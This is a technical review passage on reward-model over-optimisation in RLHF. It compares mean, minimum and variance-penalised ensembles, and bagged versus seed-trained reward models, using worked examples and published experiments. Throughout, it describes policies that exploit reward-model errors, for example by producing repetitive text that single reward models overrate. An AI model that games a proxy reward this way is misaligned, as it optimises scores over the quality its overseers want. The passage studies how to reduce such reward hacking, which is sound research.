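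The minimum has an advantage over the mean when private errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that a private error exceeds t falls as 1/t³. An error of 5t in any one of the five models is enough to raise the mean by t, so the chance of this is about 5/(5t)³, or 1/(25t³). Averaging makes extreme errors 25 times rarer, but their probability still falls as 1/t³. The minimum rises by more than t only if all five errors exceed t, and the chance of that falls as 1/t¹⁵. Both rules leave a heavy-tailed shared error unchanged. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a single reward model, finding that heavy-tailed rewards favour a pessimistic selection rule and light-tailed rewards favour an optimistic one.

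Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, but its scores on random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. They concluded that the errors are probably light-tailed, though a stronger search might find worse cases.

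If so, the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause, which Kwa and colleagues think is dependence between error and quality. Error must also depend on quality whenever the gold score falls below its starting value. If error is independent of quality, raising a response's quality can only raise its chance of winning, so best-of-n cannot do worse on average than picking a response at random.

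### Larger errors on poor responses

The dependence can be simple. Suppose half of all responses are good, with quality 1, and half are poor, with quality 0. A reward model scores both kinds with Gaussian errors that average zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for good responses and 2 for poor ones. Poor responses here stand for unusual text, far from anything in the training comparisons, on which the model has learned little. As the threshold rises, the share of good responses among those above it changes as follows:

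| Score threshold | Responses above it | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 67% | 63% |
| 1 | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 6% |

Quality rises, peaks and falls well below its starting level, although the errors have light tails and no bias at either quality level. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the spread of Gaussian errors depends on quality, best-of-n converges on the quality at which the spread is largest, even if that is worse than a random choice. When they simulated errors that grew as quality fell, four of six settings had a clear downturn in quality by n = 512. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise derives reward hacking from Gaussian scores when the scores of incorrect responses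 have a large variance.

When the spread of the errors differs between good and poor responses, pessimism can penalise one kind more than the other. The expected minimum is now 1.163·σ(y)·√(1 − ρ) below v + c, where σ(y) is the error's standard deviation on that kind of response. At ρ = 0, taking the minimum lowers the expected score of a poor response by 1.16 points more than that of a good one. The next table shows the share of good responses among the top 1.2% under each rule, a cutoff roughly as selective as best of 80. The proportions of shared and private error remain ρ and 1 − ρ for both kinds of response.

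| Rule | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Mean of five | 6% | 12% | 49% |
| Penalised mean, λ = ½ | 9% | 34% | 87% |
| Minimum of five | 15% | 46% | 91% |

With independent errors, the minimum almost eliminates the failure and the mean halves the share of poor responses. When the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.9, the mean gives no visible improvement, and 85% of the responses selected by the minimum are still poor. The minimum's extra deduction for a poor response shrinks to 0.37 points, while the shared error on poor responses has a standard deviation of 1.9.

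The advantage depends on poor responses having the larger errors. If we reverse the two standard deviations, so that good responses are the unusual ones, and select the top half of all responses at ρ = 0, 77% of the responses selected by the mean are good. With the minimum, only 47% are good, slightly fewer than with random selection, because the members disagree more about good responses, which lowers those responses' minimum scores.

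Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The highest-scoring responses were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the programming task. In one of the six, accuracy improved at n = 2 and then declined, and in three others it fell from the second sample onwards. These results cannot rule out failures at larger n, and they concern selection from a fixed policy, which moves less far from familiar text than reinforcement learning can.

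### Three responses

Suppose five reward models score three responses. Response A is good, and all five score it about right. Response B is worthless, but one model scores it far too high, which is a private error. Response C is also worthless, and all five overrate it by about 2, which is a shared error.

| | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
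| A | 1 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 6, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.69 |
| C | 0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

B has the higher mean because its one score of 6 outweighs its four scores near zero, but A has the higher minimum and penalised mean. Coste and colleagues designed their rules for responses like B, which a single faulty model overrates and the others do not.

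When C is added, it ranks first under every rule. Each of its scores is exactly one point higher than A's, so the two have the same spread, and C ranks above A under any rule whose result rises when every member's score rises. Raising λ doesn't change this, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from both. A pessimistic rule even makes an optimiser more likely to produce responses like C, because it lowers the scores of competing responses like B.

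### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p that the members' scores approximate. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays for the distance between them. The cautious score is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

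minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }.

The parameter β, which is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves, sets the price of changing the distribution. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero, with the total probability held at 1, gives Q(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/Z. Here Z = E[exp(−r/β)] under p, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The adversary thus moves weight towards low rewards. For this Q, log(Q/p) equals −r/β − log Z, so the cost β·KL(Q‖p) comes to −E_Q[r] − β log Z. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves the cautious score

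−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For k members, the expectation is the plain average of exp(−rⱼ/β) over their scores. When β is small, the lowest score dominates this average, and the expression approaches the minimum. When β is large, changing the distribution is expensive, and the expression approaches the mean. Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

mean − variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the third central moment, which measures skewness. Stopping after the second term gives the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β). The table gives the full expression for all three responses and, in the last column, the two-term version for B:

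| β | A | B | C | B, two terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 1.99 | −1.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 1.92 | −27.7 |

A overtakes B once β falls below about 13. C stays a full point ahead of A at every β.

The two-term version is exact if p is Gaussian. For B, whose scores are very skewed, it gives −1.69 at β = 1, although no member scored the response below −0.2. Hahami and colleagues point out that this version is too pessimistic at small β. They still recommend it as the default, because a few members are not enough to estimate skewness and higher terms reliably. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative standard error of about 71%. But the full expression needs no separate estimate of those terms and cannot fall below the lowest score, so it is safer for a response like B.

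The choice of β is also an assumption. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy for simplicity, but note that the two serve different purposes and need not match. Coste and colleagues' λ = ½ for best-of-n corresponds to β = 1. Setting β to the KL penalty of 0.01 that they used with PPO would give λ = 50, a penalty a hundred times as heavy.

The derivation's most important assumption is that p describes the real uncertainty about the reward. Hahami and colleagues state this as a calibration requirement, under which the variance among members has to track how wrong the scores could be. When p consists of the five scores, the adversary can only shift weight among them, because putting weight on any other value makes the KL penalty infinite. The lowest value it can give C is therefore 1.8, although the true value is 0.

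## Bagging applied to neural networks and language reward models

The correlation between the members' errors, an assumption in the worked example, depends in practice on how developers train the members. The proposal relies on resampling to keep this correlation low, but most people who build ensembles of neural networks do not resample. They train every network on all the data and rely on random initialisation and random data order to make the networks differ. The result is a seed ensemble, which machine-learning papers usually call a deep ensemble.

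### The cost of leaving out data

A bootstrap sample of N draws from N examples misses any particular example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or 37%, as N grows. Each ensemble member therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct examples, and repeats make up the rest of its sample.

Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, measured how much this lowers accuracy in image classification. They built three kinds of ensemble, each with four or five networks. In the first, the networks had different initial weights but the same training data. In the second, they had the same initial weights but each was trained on a separate bootstrap sample. In the third, both varied. The table gives the percentage of test images that each ensemble classified correctly after averaging its members' predictions. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs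 in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and network | One network | Different seeds | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Varying only the seeds gave the best result every time, and adding resampling always lowered accuracy. In the last row, bagging alone did worse than a single network.

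Either the repeated images or the missing ones could have lowered accuracy. To find out which, Lee and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images, 63% of the original 50,000. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so they attributed the drop to the missing images.

They also recorded how often at least one member classified an image correctly. Taking the minimum score relies on a similar condition, since it avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. On CIFAR-10, seeds and bagging both reached 89.9%. In the other three rows, bagging was 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points lower.

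Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, explained the choice using Breiman's concepts of strength and correlation. Resampling is a good way to make the members differ when training solves a convex problem, but a deep network has many local optima, so different initial weights can lead to different solutions without discarding data. They recommended training five networks, each on the full dataset, and reported that bagging made their results worse. Coste and colleagues followed the same practice for their ensembles of reward models.

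This reasoning may not carry over to reward models. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that random initialisation decorrelates networks better than popular methods of sampling around a single trained network. But the members of a reward-model ensemble usually start from one pretrained network, so new seeds may give them much less variety than training from scratch would.

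More recent image and text classifiers show the same loss from bagging. In *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, Hauptvogel and Igel (2024) give ensemble members unequal weights based on how often each pair makes a mistake on the same example. They tried bagging because estimating this requires examples that the members have not trained on, and bagging provides them without setting aside extra data. The bagged ensembles were less accurate than the seed ensembles in all seven combinations of dataset and network, by between 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points, but still beat the best single network in five of the seven. The seed ensembles used extra held-out data to set their weights, but they were almost as accurate with equal weights, so the extra data does not explain their lead.

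Bagging does worse than training ensemble members with different random seeds because each bagged member sees fewer distinct examples. Restoring the missing data would not necessarily make bagging the better method. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the number of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler baselines.

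### The uncertainty that seeds miss

These comparisons mostly concern the accuracy of the ensemble's average. The case for resampling is stronger for the spread among members, which a pessimistic ensemble also uses. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) writes the prediction of network i, trained on a given dataset, as

prediction = truth + e_data + e_training,i.

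Random noise in the dataset's outcomes causes one error, which is the same for every seed. The training run causes a second, and the spread among seeds reflects only this one. The proposed remedy keeps an ordinary seed ensemble for the predictions and repeats a small part of its training on new data to estimate the uncertainty due to the noise. The predictions lose no accuracy because every original member has still trained on the whole dataset.

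Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when its members differ only in their random seeds. They measured the uncertainty about a label as the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The difference is zero when all members give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are all 50%. It is log 2, or 0.69, when half the members give one label a probability of 1 and the other half give a different label a probability of 1.

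They drew B resamples of each dataset and trained B networks with different seeds on each resample. This let them separate the variation among seeds within a resample from the variation among the resamples' averages. They used Dirichlet weights instead of bootstrap counts because Dirichlet weights are random but always positive, so no example disappears completely.

| Task | Networks per resample (B) | Resampling relative to seeds | Minus 1/B |
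|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| News topics | 10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The last column applies a rough correction that Jain and Bates do not make. An average over B seeds still contains 1/B of the variance due to seeds, and their calculation counts this remainder as an effect of resampling. When the uncertainty is small, this adds about 1/B to the ratio.

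The news classifier most resembles a reward model because it is a small pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and training adjusts the entire network. With the correction, seeds account for about three quarters of its uncertainty and resampling for one quarter, so a seed ensemble would understate the uncertainty, but not by a large factor.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) make a stronger case for bootstrapping in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. They object that Nixon and colleagues tested small ensembles on data with little noise and judged each prediction separately. Their own experiments also measure joint predictions, which assign a probability to the labels of several inputs together. For example, suppose that, for two similar images, half of an ensemble's members give a 100% probability that both show cats, and the other half give a 100%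 probability that both show dogs. The ensemble's average for each image is 50% cat and 50% dog, the same as if every member had given 50% to each label. But the ensemble also predicts that the two labels will match, whereas members that gave 50% to each label independently would predict only a 50% chance of a match.

Bootstrapping improved joint predictions when some inputs had noisier labels than others. In one experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues changed the labels of a quarter of the images in five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained ensembles of ten networks, in which each network kept each training example with probability p and weighted it by 1/p. With p at 0.9 or 0.75, joint predictions were clearly better than without bootstrapping, and with p at 0.9 the individual predictions improved too. On clean CIFAR-10 data, bootstrapping did not improve on a well-tuned ensemble without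 it, and p = 0.5 hurt performance.

Omitting examples changes a prediction more where labels conflict than where they agree, so a bootstrap ensemble tends to have a wider spread where the data are noisy. Random initial weights carry no information about label noise. This difference could matter for preference data, because people are much more evenly divided on some pairs of responses than on others. The ensemble's joint predictions for two responses also matter, because choosing between them depends only on the difference between their scores.

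### Bagged reward predictors for robots and games

Christiano and colleagues used their bagged ensemble to choose which comparisons to ask people for. They sampled many pairs of clips, had every member of the ensemble predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and asked people to compare the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. They call this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and it made performance worse in some tasks in their ablation experiments, which removed one part of the method at a time.

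In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues kept the ensemble but chose the pairs at random. In another, they used a single predictor and also chose the pairs at random, because choosing by disagreement requires more than one predictor. The difference between the single predictor and the full method therefore mixes the benefit of averaging with the effect of choosing pairs by disagreement. Comparing the two ablations instead shows what averaging alone contributed. Isolating the effect of resampling would also require an ensemble whose members all trained on the same comparisons.

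Later researchers interpret the results on choosing pairs in different ways. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) says that the method needed fewer comparisons in around three quarters of the tasks. The dissertation *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* calls the results mixed, and finds that the benefit over random choice depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and task.

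A third ablation collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents performed poorly. In the full method, people kept judging the agents' new behaviour, and these judgements could correct mistakes in the predictors that the agents had begun to exploit. The full method's success is therefore weak evidence that a bagged average can resist over-optimisation without fresh labels.

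### A direct test on language reward models

Gleave and Irving tested bagging on reward models that score summaries. They started from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble member began as a copy of the same pretrained network with a new, randomly initialised final layer that produced the score. Training then adjusted all the layers.

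Gleave and Irving did not use ordinary bootstrap samples. For each ensemble member, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability. The weights stayed the same in every pass through the data, so each member ignored about half the comparisons and counted the others twice. Buja and Stuetzle found that, for smooth statistics, random halves give almost the same bagged result as bootstrap samples. Random halves leave out 50% of the distinct comparisons, while bootstrap samples leave out 37%.

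This loss of data may harm a reward model only a little. Under the law Aouad and colleagues fitted, halving a set of 90,000 comparisons would lower peak gold reward by about a tenth of what it gains when the set grows from 600 to 300,000.

The comparisons came from TL;DR, a dataset in which people judged pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. It contains 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons of news summaries were used to test the models on unfamiliar text. Single reward models trained on the full dataset matched the human choice on 61% to 65% of the TL;DR test pairs, and larger models did better. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, meaning people chose the favoured summary about as often as the model predicted.

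Good calibration does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty in a reward model. A prediction of 60% may mean that people split 60 to 40 between the two responses, or that the model had too little training data to predict the split. Only the second kind of uncertainty would shrink with more data, and disagreement between ensemble members is supposed to measure it separately.

Gleave and Irving first used disagreement to choose training data, as Christiano and colleagues had done. At each step, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for only one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried four ways of making the choice:

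- Random: any of the 16.
- Uncertainty: the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- Variance: the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.
- Thompson sampling: the option that one randomly chosen member scored highest.

None of the other three did significantly better than random choice over five training seeds. Gleave and Irving suggest that the uncertainty rule fails because it favours pairs that people disagree about, and the labels of such pairs are mostly chance. The variance rule should avoid this problem, so its failure was more surprising. It could mean that the members' disagreement predicted their errors poorly, that the rule used the disagreement badly, or that all the pairs were about equally informative.

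To test the first explanation, they replaced the human labellers with an "oracle", a reward model trained on the full human dataset. They sampled a label for each pair from the oracle's predicted probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the relabelled data. Because they knew the correct probability for every pair, they could measure the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

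If disagreement is informative, pairs with more of it should also have larger errors. Gleave and Irving ranked pairs by disagreement and by error, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike with the member correlation ρ, a higher value here is better. The correlation ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variance in error. Larger models did modestly better.

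They also trained ensembles without the 0-or-2 resampling weights, so the members differed only in their seeds. For the 117-million-parameter model, the correlation tended to be slightly higher with resampling, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The two larger models gave similar results. The number of members mattered more than whether they had trained on resampled data.

### Why disagreement was a weak guide

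Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few human labels because it keeps most of what the pretrained network has learned, but staying close to that network also limits how much the members can differ. They propose training several language models from scratch, or building uncertainty into pretraining in some other way. Their experiment does not test this explanation, since it includes no ensemble with separately pretrained members.

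They also suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough, judging by the rise in the correlation between estimated spread and error from 3 members to 42. Part of that rise probably occurs simply because larger ensembles estimate the spread with less noise. With normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is 100% with 3 members and 22% with 42. Most of this noise is gone by 42 members, so thousands more would probably add little unless they also differed in new ways.

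However, an ensemble's spread can be useful even if its correlation with the size of error is only 0.36. If half of all responses had errors with a standard deviation of 1 and half had errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the spread showed exactly which were which, the rank correlation between spread and size of error would still be only 0.35, because many responses with a wide spread would have small errors by chance. Yet in the worked example, which used these same standard deviations, taking the minimum of five members with independent errors removed most of the poor responses from the top-scoring responses.

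So a weak correlation does not rule out a useful penalty. The penalty's usefulness also depends on whether the largest errors come with wide or narrow spreads, which a single figure for all the summaries does not show. The test also used existing summaries, while a policy under optimisation is trained to write new ones that score highly. On those, disagreement could predict error better if unfamiliar text made the members diverge, or worse if the policy found errors that they all share.

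Using an oracle also hides some shared errors. If the human labellers favoured a feature for a bad reason and the oracle learned to favour it too, the experiment treats that preference as correct. Gleave and Irving describe a real case from an earlier project, in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and the resulting model learned to copy the article's opening sentences. The researchers attributed this to labellers who were short of time and preferred copied sentences because they were quick to check for accuracy. Bagged members trained on such data would all reward copying.

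Gleave and Irving found that resampling made little measurable difference to how well disagreement tracked error on ordinary summaries. They give risk-averse reinforcement learning as one of their motives, but they did not optimise a policy, so their results do not show how much over-optimisation a bagged ensemble would allow.

### Bootstrapped reward models under optimisation

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) optimised a policy against bootstrapped reward models. The pessimism in the title refers to a constraint that keeps the policy close to its starting point during an earlier training stage, not to how the reward scores are combined. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on general preference data, at three strengths of this constraint. They then trained it further on school mathematics problems, using the mean score of three bootstrapped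 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward models. They measured how much the reward models disagreed but did not subtract this disagreement from the reward.

Their measure of reward hacking rose with the strength of the restraint, from 31 to 43 to 146, and average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. But three conditions would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the measure has problems. It subtracts the growth in the share of correct answers from the growth in the reward models' score, each relative to its starting value, and adds up only the periods when this gap is positive. Yet the plotted gap was mostly negative, meaning the share of correct answers had grown by more than the score.

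Under the weakest restraint, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would produce values of this size, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by about 0.0000001. The gap would also be strongly negative whenever the policy answered anything correctly, which would tend to keep the hacking measure low in this condition regardless of what the reward models did.

Sahoo and colleagues did not test a single reward model or an ensemble whose members differed only in their seeds. Even if their measure were sound, the experiment could not show whether resampling reduced over-optimisation. Showing that would require training the same policy against bagged and seed ensembles of equal size and comparing the results.

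## Five reward models that differ only by random seed: the strongest positive result

Coste and colleagues optimised a policy against seed ensembles but did not train any bagged ones. Their results are the clearest evidence so far that pessimistic aggregation can reduce over-optimisation in language models.

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-reward method to open models. The policy and the proxy reward models came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the developers of AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF, had trained on human preferences. The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped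 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

The five members of each ensemble started from the same fine-tuned language model and trained on all 46,000 comparisons for five epochs (passes through the data). They differed only in the initial weights of the final scoring layer and in the order of the data. Coste and colleagues chose not to resample because training on less data raises validation loss and makes reward models perform worse. Their experiment therefore tests pessimistic ensembles but provides no direct evidence about bagging.

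### Best-of-n: most of the gain came from averaging

The best-of-n experiments went up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. At 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models achieved gold scores about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, the gain was about 75%. The gold score never began to fall under the minimum or the penalised mean with λ = ½, but it did under the plain mean with flipped labels.

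The percentages make the effect look larger than it is. They compare the methods at the largest n, after single models have over-optimised, so a developer who stopped optimising near a single model's peak would lose less. A percentage gain in a reward model's score also depends on where the score's zero is set, a problem that win rates avoid. With the same 44-million-parameter models and flipped labels, the response chosen by the ensemble had the higher gold score 58% of the time under all three rules.

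Coste and colleagues conclude that pessimism "practically eliminates" over-optimisation in best-of-n, with or without flipped labels. The result without flipped labels is weak evidence, because they found over-optimisation hard to observe in that condition even with single reward models.

The win rates for the smallest and largest reward models show how much pessimism added to averaging. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons that the ensemble won against single reward models of the same size, all trained with 25% flipped labels:

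| Reward models | Optimisation | Mean | Penalised mean, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n, most of the ensemble's lead comes from taking the plain mean of the members' scores. In reinforcement learning with PPO, more than half of it comes from the penalty, and nearly all of it does with the smallest models. This is what we would expect from the worked example if reinforcement learning takes the policy further into unusual text, where the members' errors are larger and more varied.

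### Reinforcement learning: pessimism worked best with a small KL penalty

Under PPO without a KL penalty, using the minimum or the penalised mean of the five models' rewards reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it over 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it gained much less gold reward.

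In their main comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL penalty that produced its best final gold score. With flipped labels, the best penalty was 0.1 for the plain mean and 0.01 for the rest. Developers have no gold model, so they could not tune the penalty this way. But the pessimistic rules did not depend heavily on that choice, since both matched or beat the average single model at every penalty strength they tested.

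They also extended training to 10,000 steps with the KL penalty at 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best, and Coste and colleagues suggest that this would continue however far the policy was optimised. But extra steps do not keep adding optimisation pressure when the penalty is fixed, because the penalised objective has an optimum at a finite distance from the starting policy. Once training nears that optimum, further steps change little. A smaller penalty or a stronger optimiser would be a harder test.

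Coste and colleagues also measured disagreement during PPO as the variance of the five models' scores. With flipped labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% when it optimised the penalised mean with λ = 0.1. With clean labels, disagreement started much lower and almost tripled when the policy optimised the mean.

The growth in variance under the mean supports the third claim in the argument for pessimistic ensembles, that disagreement indicates wrong scores. As the policy searched for high average scores, it moved towards responses on which the members differed. The small growth under the penalised mean is less informative because training penalised variance. The variance would have stayed low whether the policy found good responses or ones that all five members overrated. The higher gold score is the evidence that the penalty helped.

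Validation loss did not predict which reward models would fail. The model with the highest loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble relies on such differences between members.

### Four or five members were enough

Performance improved noticeably from three members to four, but in most cases five did about as well as four. Coste and colleagues recommend four or five and expect diminishing returns beyond that. They also found that most reasonable values of λ worked well.

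The variance formula predicts this flattening whatever the correlation between members. Averaging three members removes two thirds of the private variance, a fourth removes another 8% of the original amount, and a fifth another 5%. The effect of taking the minimum also grows more slowly with each added member. The minimum lies on average 0.85 standard deviations of private error below the members' expected score with three members, 1.03 with four and 1.16 with five. So the flattening does not show that the ensemble removed most of the error. If most of the error were shared, the curve would flatten at the same number of members, but with a smaller total gain.

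### Why random label flips favour ensembles

Coste and colleagues flipped labels regardless of what the responses said. This noise makes individual comparisons wrong without teaching the reward model a false rule. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. If a researcher flips 25% of the labels at random, the longer response still wins half the time, so the reward model does not learn to favour length. If the researcher flips the same number of labels, but only in pairs where the shorter response is better, the longer response wins 75% of the time. A reward model that used only length would then score the longer response log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10 points, higher. All five members would learn to favour longer responses, and no way of combining their scores would remove that bias.

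Random flips make true patterns harder to learn. If some feature appears in the better response 52% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels reduces that to 51%. Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many comparisons, so for such weak patterns, 46,000 noisy labels are about as informative as 11,500 clean ones. The flips therefore add sampling error, which depends on which labels happened to flip and has no consistent direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a convergence rate for the average of several reward models. That average can approach the true reward only if the models share no error, and random flips come much closer to meeting this condition than biased labels do.

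However, in this experiment the same labels were flipped for every member, so the members' errors can cancel out only if they respond to the same wrong labels in different ways. A network with enough parameters to fit individual comparisons can do this, because its starting weights and the order of the data influence how it fits each wrong label. The variance among members started much higher with flipped labels than without, which suggests that this happened.

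In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) repeated the PPO experiment with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 25% label noise. They used the lowest of three members' scores as the reward. The ensemble failed to prevent over-optimisation when each member had trained for one epoch, and needed at least three epochs to succeed. Gao and colleagues had found that repeated training on the same comparisons left a single model's gold score unchanged. So the extra epochs may have helped by making the members differ more, as each fitted the noisy labels in its own way, though Ahmed and colleagues did not test this.

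All members of a seed ensemble must still share some of the error caused by the flipped labels. Resampling could expose part of this error, because each member would miss a different set of flipped comparisons. The members would then disagree more where wrong labels had influenced the scores, and a pessimistic rule could penalise that disagreement. Bagging could therefore help most when labels are noisy, although each member would have less data. Coste and colleagues used the full dataset, so their results don't show whether bagging would have beaten their seed ensembles.

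In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how label noise affects the benefit of an ensemble. They trained 12,000 small reward models on numerical representations of responses, which a language model had computed in advance. Half were small neural networks and half were boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects earlier trees' errors. A gold model supplied 500 to 10,000 comparisons, with error rates of roughly 5%, 30%, 40% and 45%. Averaging ten models improved performance significantly, but the benefit was smaller when the error rate was low. The boosted trees generally gained more than the networks, which is consistent with Breiman's work on unstable learners.

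This confirms that ensembles have an advantage when labels are noisy, but it covers only averaging. Sun, Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to "conservative modeling approaches", but they used the plain mean, which does not penalise disagreement between the reward models.

### How realistic the noise was

Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels because human labellers often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons or more. But two people disagree more often than either one errs. If each independently mislabels 25% of comparisons, they agree on 62.5% of them (0.75² + 0.25²). For 75% agreement, each would need an error rate of only about 15%. Coste and colleagues report that human agreement typically ranges from 60% to 75%, so their simulation is near the noisy end of that range, where ensembles have more to gain.

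Human errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across easy and hard comparisons. Sun, Shen and colleagues simulated labels that were noisier when two responses had similar gold scores, and Aouad and colleagues likewise drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Uniform flips, by contrast, reverse obvious choices as often as close ones. A wrong label gives a loss of about 5 on a pair with a score gap of 5, compared with 0.69 on a pair with equal scores, so training pushes the reward model harder to fit wrong labels on obvious choices. This may create large, isolated errors, the kind that taking the minimum handles best.

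People often disagree for consistent reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differing tastes in response style, which contradicts the common assumption that disagreement is noise. If most labellers in a dataset prefer a certain style, every ensemble member trained on it will learn to reward that style.

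The gold model also limits what the experiment can detect, because it is a neural network with errors of its own. Coste and colleagues reproduce answers to a prompt asking for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained by PPO against a single reward model produced a long answer that repeated the same phrases about being "a major hub". The policies trained against ensembles avoided the repetition, but the one trained on the minimum placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the one trained on the penalised mean placed it 70 miles east of the city, so at least one is wrong. Coste and colleagues describe the pessimistic methods' answers as strong, and a gold model that does not check facts could also score them highly. One example is not enough to tell how common such errors are, but a rising gold score can conceal them.

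### Larger models and human labels

In later tests, ensembles have delayed over-optimisation more consistently than they have eliminated it. Ahmed and colleagues obtained a favourable result at 1.3 billion parameters, but they kept the 25% label noise and used a gold model from the same family as their proxies.

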